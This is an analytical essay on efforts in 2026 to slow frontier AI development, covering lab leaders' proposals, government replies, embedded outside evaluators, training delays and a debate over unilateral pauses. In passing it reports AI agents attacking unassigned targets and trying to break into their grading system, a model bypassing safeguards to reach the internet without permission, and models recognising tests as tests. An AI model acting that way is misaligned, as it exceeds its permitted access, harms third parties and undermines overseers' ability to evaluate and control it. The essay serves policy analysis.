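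The warnings in September were blunter. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) and monitoring to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days earlier.

On 8 September, the day Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States couldn't pause, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon had worked at OpenAI before and did not want to contribute to a race between the two. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

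### Amodei's plan

Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive said much of this himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they were making models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to break into the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

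When others proposed slowing down in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he favoured slowing down, because models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, which gave researchers something relevant to study. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

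His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

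Amodei divided the international step into levels of increasing difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the first three: a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, tests of models before release, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The last level was a full pause. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

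*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out a weakness in that comparison. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. An evaluator inside could tell them apart. A speed limit that covered China would therefore need evaluators in Chinese companies too, or some other evidence that American officials trusted.

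Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outsiders watch it. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this is not the same as slowing down, and that every part of the plan that would slow anyone depended on somebody else. A company that wanted to reassure its rivals might well start this way, but so might one that meant to keep racing, because being watched would hold it back much less than stopping.

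Amodei's rivals replied to his essay within two days. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", but that the details still needed work. Sam Altman went furthest. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that he agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

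Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because doing so would be "ill-advised" given safety concerns. Musk's endorsement involved no commitment, and IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres.

### How the governments answered

President Trump rejected the idea within three days of the essay, calling fears about AI a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He made the familiar argument that whoever wins AI wins.

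Amodei's proposal was no better received in China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese response was to dismiss it as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei had given the newspaper some grounds for saying so, since in the same essay he backed limits on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted the United States both to slow down and to stay ahead. The New Indian Express compares this to the Subversion world in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. It argues that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more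 afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips, yet Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing.

Trump's tone had softened by the end of the month. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists what the companies promised:

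- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four measures limits how fast anyone develops AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

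The two governments did talk. The incident channel Trump and Xi agreed on in September might stop an accident from becoming a crisis, and the comparison of testing methods Bessent expected in November could lead to the second of Amodei's levels. But neither measure restricts what either country can build, so neither gives either government a reason to believe the other is slowing down.

### Who let the evaluators in

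Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators fairly quickly. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block what they publish, and it can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

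OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Evaluators who depend on frank conversations with staff will learn less if staff are afraid to speak, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

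On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

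Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives each group the access it thinks that group's project needs, whereas METR's team at Anthropic can look around much as an employee could. This matters for detecting cheating, because a company that chooses what evaluators study can steer them away from whatever it wants to hide. OpenAI described the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

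### Slower training, steady releases

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. But both companies kept releasing frontier models, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes, and said they meant to slow the pace rather than stop.

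The timeline combines dates from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Slowing down | Carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns | |
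| Mid-October to 18 November | | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors it has delayed training a new model | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces the delay publicly and adds a waiting period | |

Releases are an imperfect measure of speed. A model released in November may have finished training months earlier, so a delay in training shows up in releases only later. Still, customers and rivals watching the market in the autumn of 2026 would have seen little sign of a slowdown.

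Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, since American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay looks smaller when compared with the speed of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take about six months, or seven and a half months if all work stopped for six weeks. Anthropic delayed pretraining but continued much of its other work.

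Tech Trenches is more suspicious, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The company had already disclosed the delay to investors in October, when it listed the cost of safety measures as a business risk. Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. METR's researchers could in principle check the rest, which illustrates why evaluators matter to any agreement on pace.

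### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei announced the delay in a second essay on 30 November, where he also outlined a law for frontier companies. It would require them to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to admit embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Companies would also have to improve their safeguards before their models passed certain capability levels. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei did not specify those levels and wanted a qualified agency to set them.

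The most novel proposal is a waiting period between generations of AI. After training a model much more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

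If each generation of AI takes 90 days to build using the one before it, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle only slightly, to 104 days, while a 90-day wait doubles it. If self-improvement becomes so fast that a generation takes only ten days, a company could go through about 36 generations in a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. The rule would therefore slow development little while people still do much of the work, and most when AI is improving fastest.

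The real effect would be weaker than in this example, because the company could keep using its older models in the meantime. The effect also depends on who decides what counts as safety work. For instance, a study of how a model reasons could help make the model both safer and more capable. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work at the company.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. They argued that people could lose control of even an AI system whose goals matched their own if it was too far beyond their understanding. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over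 its future.

OpenAI suggested measuring a model's capability with perplexity, a score for how well the model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. It also promised to publish its own scores over time, although rivals could learn from them. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki had acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its private code. The company didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

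The two companies disagreed mainly about who should enforce a slowdown. OpenAI's proposal relied on standards that laboratories would agree among themselves, while Amodei wanted a law, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger everyone. The game theory supports Amodei on that point, since one company that thinks the risk is low can undo a voluntary agreement.

At the start of December, Amodei's proposal was still only an outline. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders went much further and would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill had not become law either. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, which could improve the chances of some kind of regulation.

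States could act without Congress. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits.

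### Sincere alarm or self-interest

On the most hopeful reading, public agreement among rivals itself changed the race. Before September, a chief executive could fear that calling for a slowdown would look weak. Afterwards, the heads of four leading companies had all called for one, and each knew that the others had. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators the same day, although OpenAI later delivered less than he had promised. Amodei praised OpenAI's work on perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, which any agreement on pace would need.

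Yet agreement about the danger did not give the companies much confidence in one another. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training at a "real competitive cost" and was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed similar standards. OpenAI faced the difficulty of an assurance game, because it knew that its rivals were worried but not whether they would hold back.

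Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that OpenAI's rules said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Rodriguez also says that OpenAI released Astra even though the researchers who tested it had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe, partly because the model could recognise about half of the tests as tests.

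A more cynical reading is that the companies were protecting their lead or preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules written around a few rich laboratories would let those laboratories shut out newcomers. Between Amodei's two essays, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and a reputation for caution may have helped. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

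Some facts fit this reading badly. AI stocks fell after the first calls for a slowdown, and OpenAI postponed its share sale. Amodei's law would apply to frontier companies and not to smaller ones, so it would be a poor way to keep out newcomers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also opposed letting a federal law override stricter state laws in most areas, or shield companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted friendly regulation would probably have asked for both protections.

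Self-interest and sincere alarm can also lead to the same behaviour. Going by the model by Roussel and colleagues, a company that is well ahead could have good reason to propose a slowdown even if it cared only about itself. That makes its motives hard to judge, but it doesn't make the proposal a bad one. It is also a reason to watch what the companies further behind do. Google released four frontier models in about five weeks, and in September one of its staff, Logan Kilpatrick, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay that same month.

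Alberto thinks the obstacle had moved from the companies, which were afraid, to the governments, which were not. Trump's first response and China's both support this. Governments also control much of what the companies said they needed, such as permission to coordinate and a law that binds everyone. But the companies bear more responsibility than this view suggests. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before dealing with safety. The delays by OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can slow some of its work without permission, though whether it should go further while its rivals carry on is a separate dispute.

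### How Harris's premises fared

The year's events give some support to Harris's first premise, that almost nobody wants to go where the race leads. One objection to this premise is that a few decision-makers are happy with the present course, but their own statements that they are not weaken it. Still, most of them objected to the race's speed, not its destination. Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Coxon and Casar, who rejected the course itself, were not running frontier companies.

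Good evidence also supports part of the second premise, that companies keep going because they think the race is inevitable. The employees named competitive pressure as the reason nobody would slow down alone. Even after calling for slower progress, Amodei described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The word "undesirable" is a problem for Harris, though, because a company that considers a pause undesirable would not stop merely because it learned that a pause was possible.

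No one has tested whether believing the AI race is inevitable makes it so. A test would require the people in charge to stop believing that their rivals will race, so that others could see whether they slowed down. That didn't happen in 2026. American officials still expected China to carry on, Chinese commentators read the American proposal as an attempt to hold China back, and the companies still couldn't see enough of one another's work to be sure.

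These events partly tested the fourth premise. Alarm about the pace was close to common knowledge among the heads of the leading American companies, and some coordination followed within weeks. They coordinated on evaluators, which required relatively little sacrifice and could make later promises believable, but not on a limit that would have made them give up a lead. The governments never met the premise's condition, since one president was calling the danger a hoax two days after the companies agreed it was real.

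## Whether one company should stop first

By the autumn of 2026, many people who feared the AI race agreed that the best outcome was a pause that everyone joined. They disagreed about what a worried company should do in the meantime. Some thought it should stop building more capable models even if its rivals carried on. Others thought this would only hand the lead to companies that cared less about safety.

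### Three kinds of restraint

A company's restraint can depend on its rivals in different ways.

| Kind of restraint | If rivals keep racing | If rivals stop |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | The company stays stopped | The company stays stopped |
| Conditional | The company keeps racing | The company stops |
| Provisional | The company stops for a while, then resumes | The company stays stopped |

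Conditional restraint is the easiest kind to support, because a company gives up nothing until its rivals do too. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would join. "I think so," he replied, according to Shapira's *Special Report* (2026). *Open Thread 424* noted in March that Anthropic had expressed interest in a promise of this kind but had not made one.

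If three companies each promise to stop once the other two have stopped, all three can keep their promises and go on racing forever. The race can end only if one company stops first or all three stop at once.

Stopping first can work in an assurance game, because a rival that sees the company stop does best to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival keeps racing, and an unconditional stop gives the rival its best outcome. A provisional pause limits the company's loss, because the company can return to the race. It also gives the rival a reason to stop, since the rival can't count on being the only one still racing.

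### The case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against stopping alone in an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for a set of demands he thought were becoming popular. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his definition in a reply of 2 November. Under SURA, safety-minded companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do, worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries race on. Alexander objected that people who made these demands had no plan for what to do if the race continued anyway.

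His own argument has five main steps:

1. The best plan is a global pause, which he calls Plan A.
2. Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on what companies do without it, which he calls Plan C.
3. Under Plan C, people are safer if the leading companies care about safety and have a lead they can spend on safety work.
4. If those companies stop alone, or their most worried employees leave, they lose that lead or the will to use it well.
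5. People should therefore work for a global pause without ruining Plan C, and SURA ruins it.

Alexander opposes the race. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) describes the deal he wants between the United States and China, which would not require either to trust the other. Both governments would know where all the advanced chips were, and either could eventually halt work at any data centre.

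Mowshowitz accepts the second step and calls it Alexander's strongest point. He disputes the fifth. He agrees that Plan C would suffer if every safety-minded company and employee stopped. But one more resignation or call to stop is a much smaller change, and he expects reasonable resignations and calls to help even Plan C.

Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening if a careful company keeps going, and that a pause would give people a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The table shows roughly how likely a pause would have to become for stopping to be the better choice.

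| Chance of avoiding catastrophe without a global pause, if the careful company keeps going | The same chance if it has stopped | Chance of a global pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 36% |
| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% |

In the first row, continuing gives people a 72.5% chance, close to Alexander's estimate of 75%. Stopping would have to more than triple the chance of a global pause to do as well. In the second row, the careful company's lead makes little difference, so a much smaller increase is enough. The third row represents someone who thinks catastrophe is likely without a global pause, whoever leads. Alexander recognises that such a person has more reason to favour SURA, but the second row shows that an optimist can favour it too.

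All three rows assume that stopping makes a global pause more likely. Alexander thinks SURA would make one less likely, and if so, stopping alone would fail in every row. Mowshowitz expects SURA to make a pause more likely.

### Whether there would be a lead to spend

Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C had at least a 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve the alignment problem alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander explained that he had started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe and guessed that a really good version of the plan would carry a little less than half that risk. He therefore did not base the 90% on an estimate of what researchers could achieve in those months.

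The lead may also be much shorter. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. If several careful companies paused together, as Alexander would like, they would need a lead only over the companies that refused to join. That lead could be longer, but Plan C would then also require an agreement between rivals.

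Plan C would also require the leading company to use up its lead. It would have to keep racing until AI is about to become dangerous and then stop, when racing is most tempting. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to slow or stop alone if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. The third version dropped that commitment, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces. The list also includes a comment by the company that "you can't do safety from second place".

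But there is a case for waiting. If safety researchers learn more from stronger models, as Amodei argues, a company that stops too early may use up its lead before it would be most useful. The company would also lose influence while stopped. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still grants that commercial success helps Anthropic influence policy and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

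### A pause that can end

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that Alexander attacked the weakest form of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities. It moves the researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

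This answers much of Alexander's fourth step. The company would keep its staff and keep selling its existing models, so its customers would have less reason to leave. It would still fall behind by roughly the length of the pause. A LessWrong post from mid-2026, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, suggests a three-month pause that outsiders could verify, and argues that slower rivals could not catch up much in that time. That seems optimistic, because three months could use up much of the lead over China.

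Irving also argues that a conditional promise is not always easier to obtain than a pause. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams. A company that promises to stop if others do has to decide whether they really have stopped, and Irving doubts that companies readily act on such ambiguous evidence. For example, if a rival cancels its largest training run but keeps experimenting with better algorithms, it is unclear whether it has paused.

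In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. But it left the details to later agreements, so outsiders can't say exactly when it would have to stop.

A clearer trigger for pausing would help. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that a company pause certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then hear about the result and pause related work too, and work would resume only once adequate safeguards were in place. Everyone would have to accept the tests beforehand, and a test can miss a dangerous capability.

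Irving's own proposal still has some of this ambiguity, because the company has to judge whether others have followed before it decides to resume. But it will already have stopped, so the pause continues if it can't decide, whereas a company that has only made a conditional promise to stop keeps racing while it is unsure whether the condition has been met.

AI development might be hard to resume after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a momentum of investment that a pause would break, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long stoppage unlikely. She compares the fear of one to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.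 Grace is more convincing about humanity as a whole, which won't forget a technology this valuable, but wolajacy's concern has more force for a single company, whose investors could move their money to a rival. Anthropic has just raised $81 billion, so it could probably survive a few months with unhappy investors.

### Whether good intentions justify racing

Mowshowitz's most basic objection is moral. He argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason not to. He calls such work deontologically evil, meaning that it breaks a moral rule whatever its consequences, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. But he accepts that costs and benefits can sometimes justify breaking such rules.

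In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone more zealous. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this answer ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves. Alexander's argument also rests only on consequences, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks George should refuse. Mowshowitz's position lies between Alexander's and Williams's, and requires the careful company to prove that its work makes people safer.

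Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that any company can be trusted to judge this about itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he argues that Plan C is equivalent to openly nationalist calls for America to win. Both rest on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and we should therefore build it before the bad guys do. Buterin prefers rules that would make the world better if everybody followed them, but if everybody followed Plan C, every company that believed it was one of the good guys would race. He says he learned this principle partly from Alexander's earlier essays.

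If one company really were much more careful than the rest, the world might be safer with that company in front. But any company can misuse this argument. Its rivals can't easily check how careful it is, and every company has a strong interest in believing that it is the careful one. A Chinese laboratory that distrusts American companies could make the same argument. Buterin's objection is therefore stronger against Plan C as a public policy than against the claim that one particular company should lead.

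*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length a post in which Alexander answered Buterin. Alexander repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the second might fail. But if bargaining failed, he saw no reason to press the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or a country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

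Pace replies with different analogies. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too?

The two sets of analogies differ in how much harm the better side does. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger the whole world, but the citizens' coup would do much of the damage it was meant to prevent. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful company adds little to the danger of the race, and Pace's fit if it adds a lot. Neither set fits Irving's proposal very well, because a provisional pause is more like a ceasefire that ends if the other side keeps shooting.

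### What a first mover can change

A company that stops first might convince worried rivals that others are willing to hold back, and so give them the confidence to pause too.

Stopping can also show that a company means what it says, because an insincere company would be less willing to do it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a company sincerely wants restraint. Suppose also that every sincere company would publish a statement in favour of a pause, but so would 90% of insincere ones. The statement should then raise the rival's estimate only to 32%. If half of sincere companies would stop training for three months, but only 5% of insincere ones would, seeing the company stop should raise the estimate from 30% to 81%.

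When Anthropic spoke in June 2026 of the need for an option to pause, Marcus dismissed it as a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*. Anthropic's decision that spring to withhold its Mythos model from general release was harder to dismiss, because the company might have lost revenue by it. The LessWrong post says that decision caused a political stir, and that the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. But a commenter points out that banks with large security budgets had also told the US Treasury that Mythos was a serious matter. Others doubted that a pause over a vaguer fear would have the same effect as one over a model's obvious skill at hacking.

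People can doubt a company's motives even when its choices cost it money. Amodei lists several such choices that he says Anthropic has made, including delaying Mythos, its dispute with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and concedes that critics could find an ulterior motive for each. The Pentagon dispute seems to have helped Anthropic's business. If restraint is profitable, it is weaker evidence of a company's sincerity, but rivals have more reason to copy it.

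The same reasoning applies to employees who resign. Mowshowitz thinks resigning while raising the alarm obviously works. His *AI #195* (2026) notes that Jacob Coxon pledged to donate his equity after leaving Anthropic, which makes it harder to accuse him of seeking profit. Sharma and Monalisa (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, think the alarm was harder to dismiss because researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of it. The case supports both resigning and staying, because Coxon's departure drew attention and his former colleagues could add to it only because they had stayed.

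The third possibility is that the first company to stop only gives up its place in the race. Its customers and engineers go to rivals, which use the extra money and talent to advance faster, and frontier AI development continues as before.

These effects would have different visible results. If a pause works by raising confidence, we should see companies that were already worried stop soon afterwards, without a new accident or law to explain it. If it works by showing sincerity, a pause that loses customers should impress rivals and officials more than a brief delay, and change what they say about the company's motives. If it only hands over the lead, we should see rivals gain customers and staff and train their next models no later than planned.

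These are hard to tell apart in the events of autumn 2026, because too much happened at once. Mowshowitz's *The Curve Bends You* (2026) credits the combination of the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon and "various surrounding events" with waking up the laboratories, the public and Washington. Google kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some training, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had told Google that it would resume training unless Google stopped too.

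A company could make its pause more informative by saying beforehand which rivals had to do what, and by what date, for the pause to continue, and by letting outside evaluators report whether everyone had complied. If nobody followed, that would be evidence against the idea that worried companies are only waiting for someone to go first. It would not show that Hassabis was insincere in January, because he was asked about a pause that every company and country had joined.
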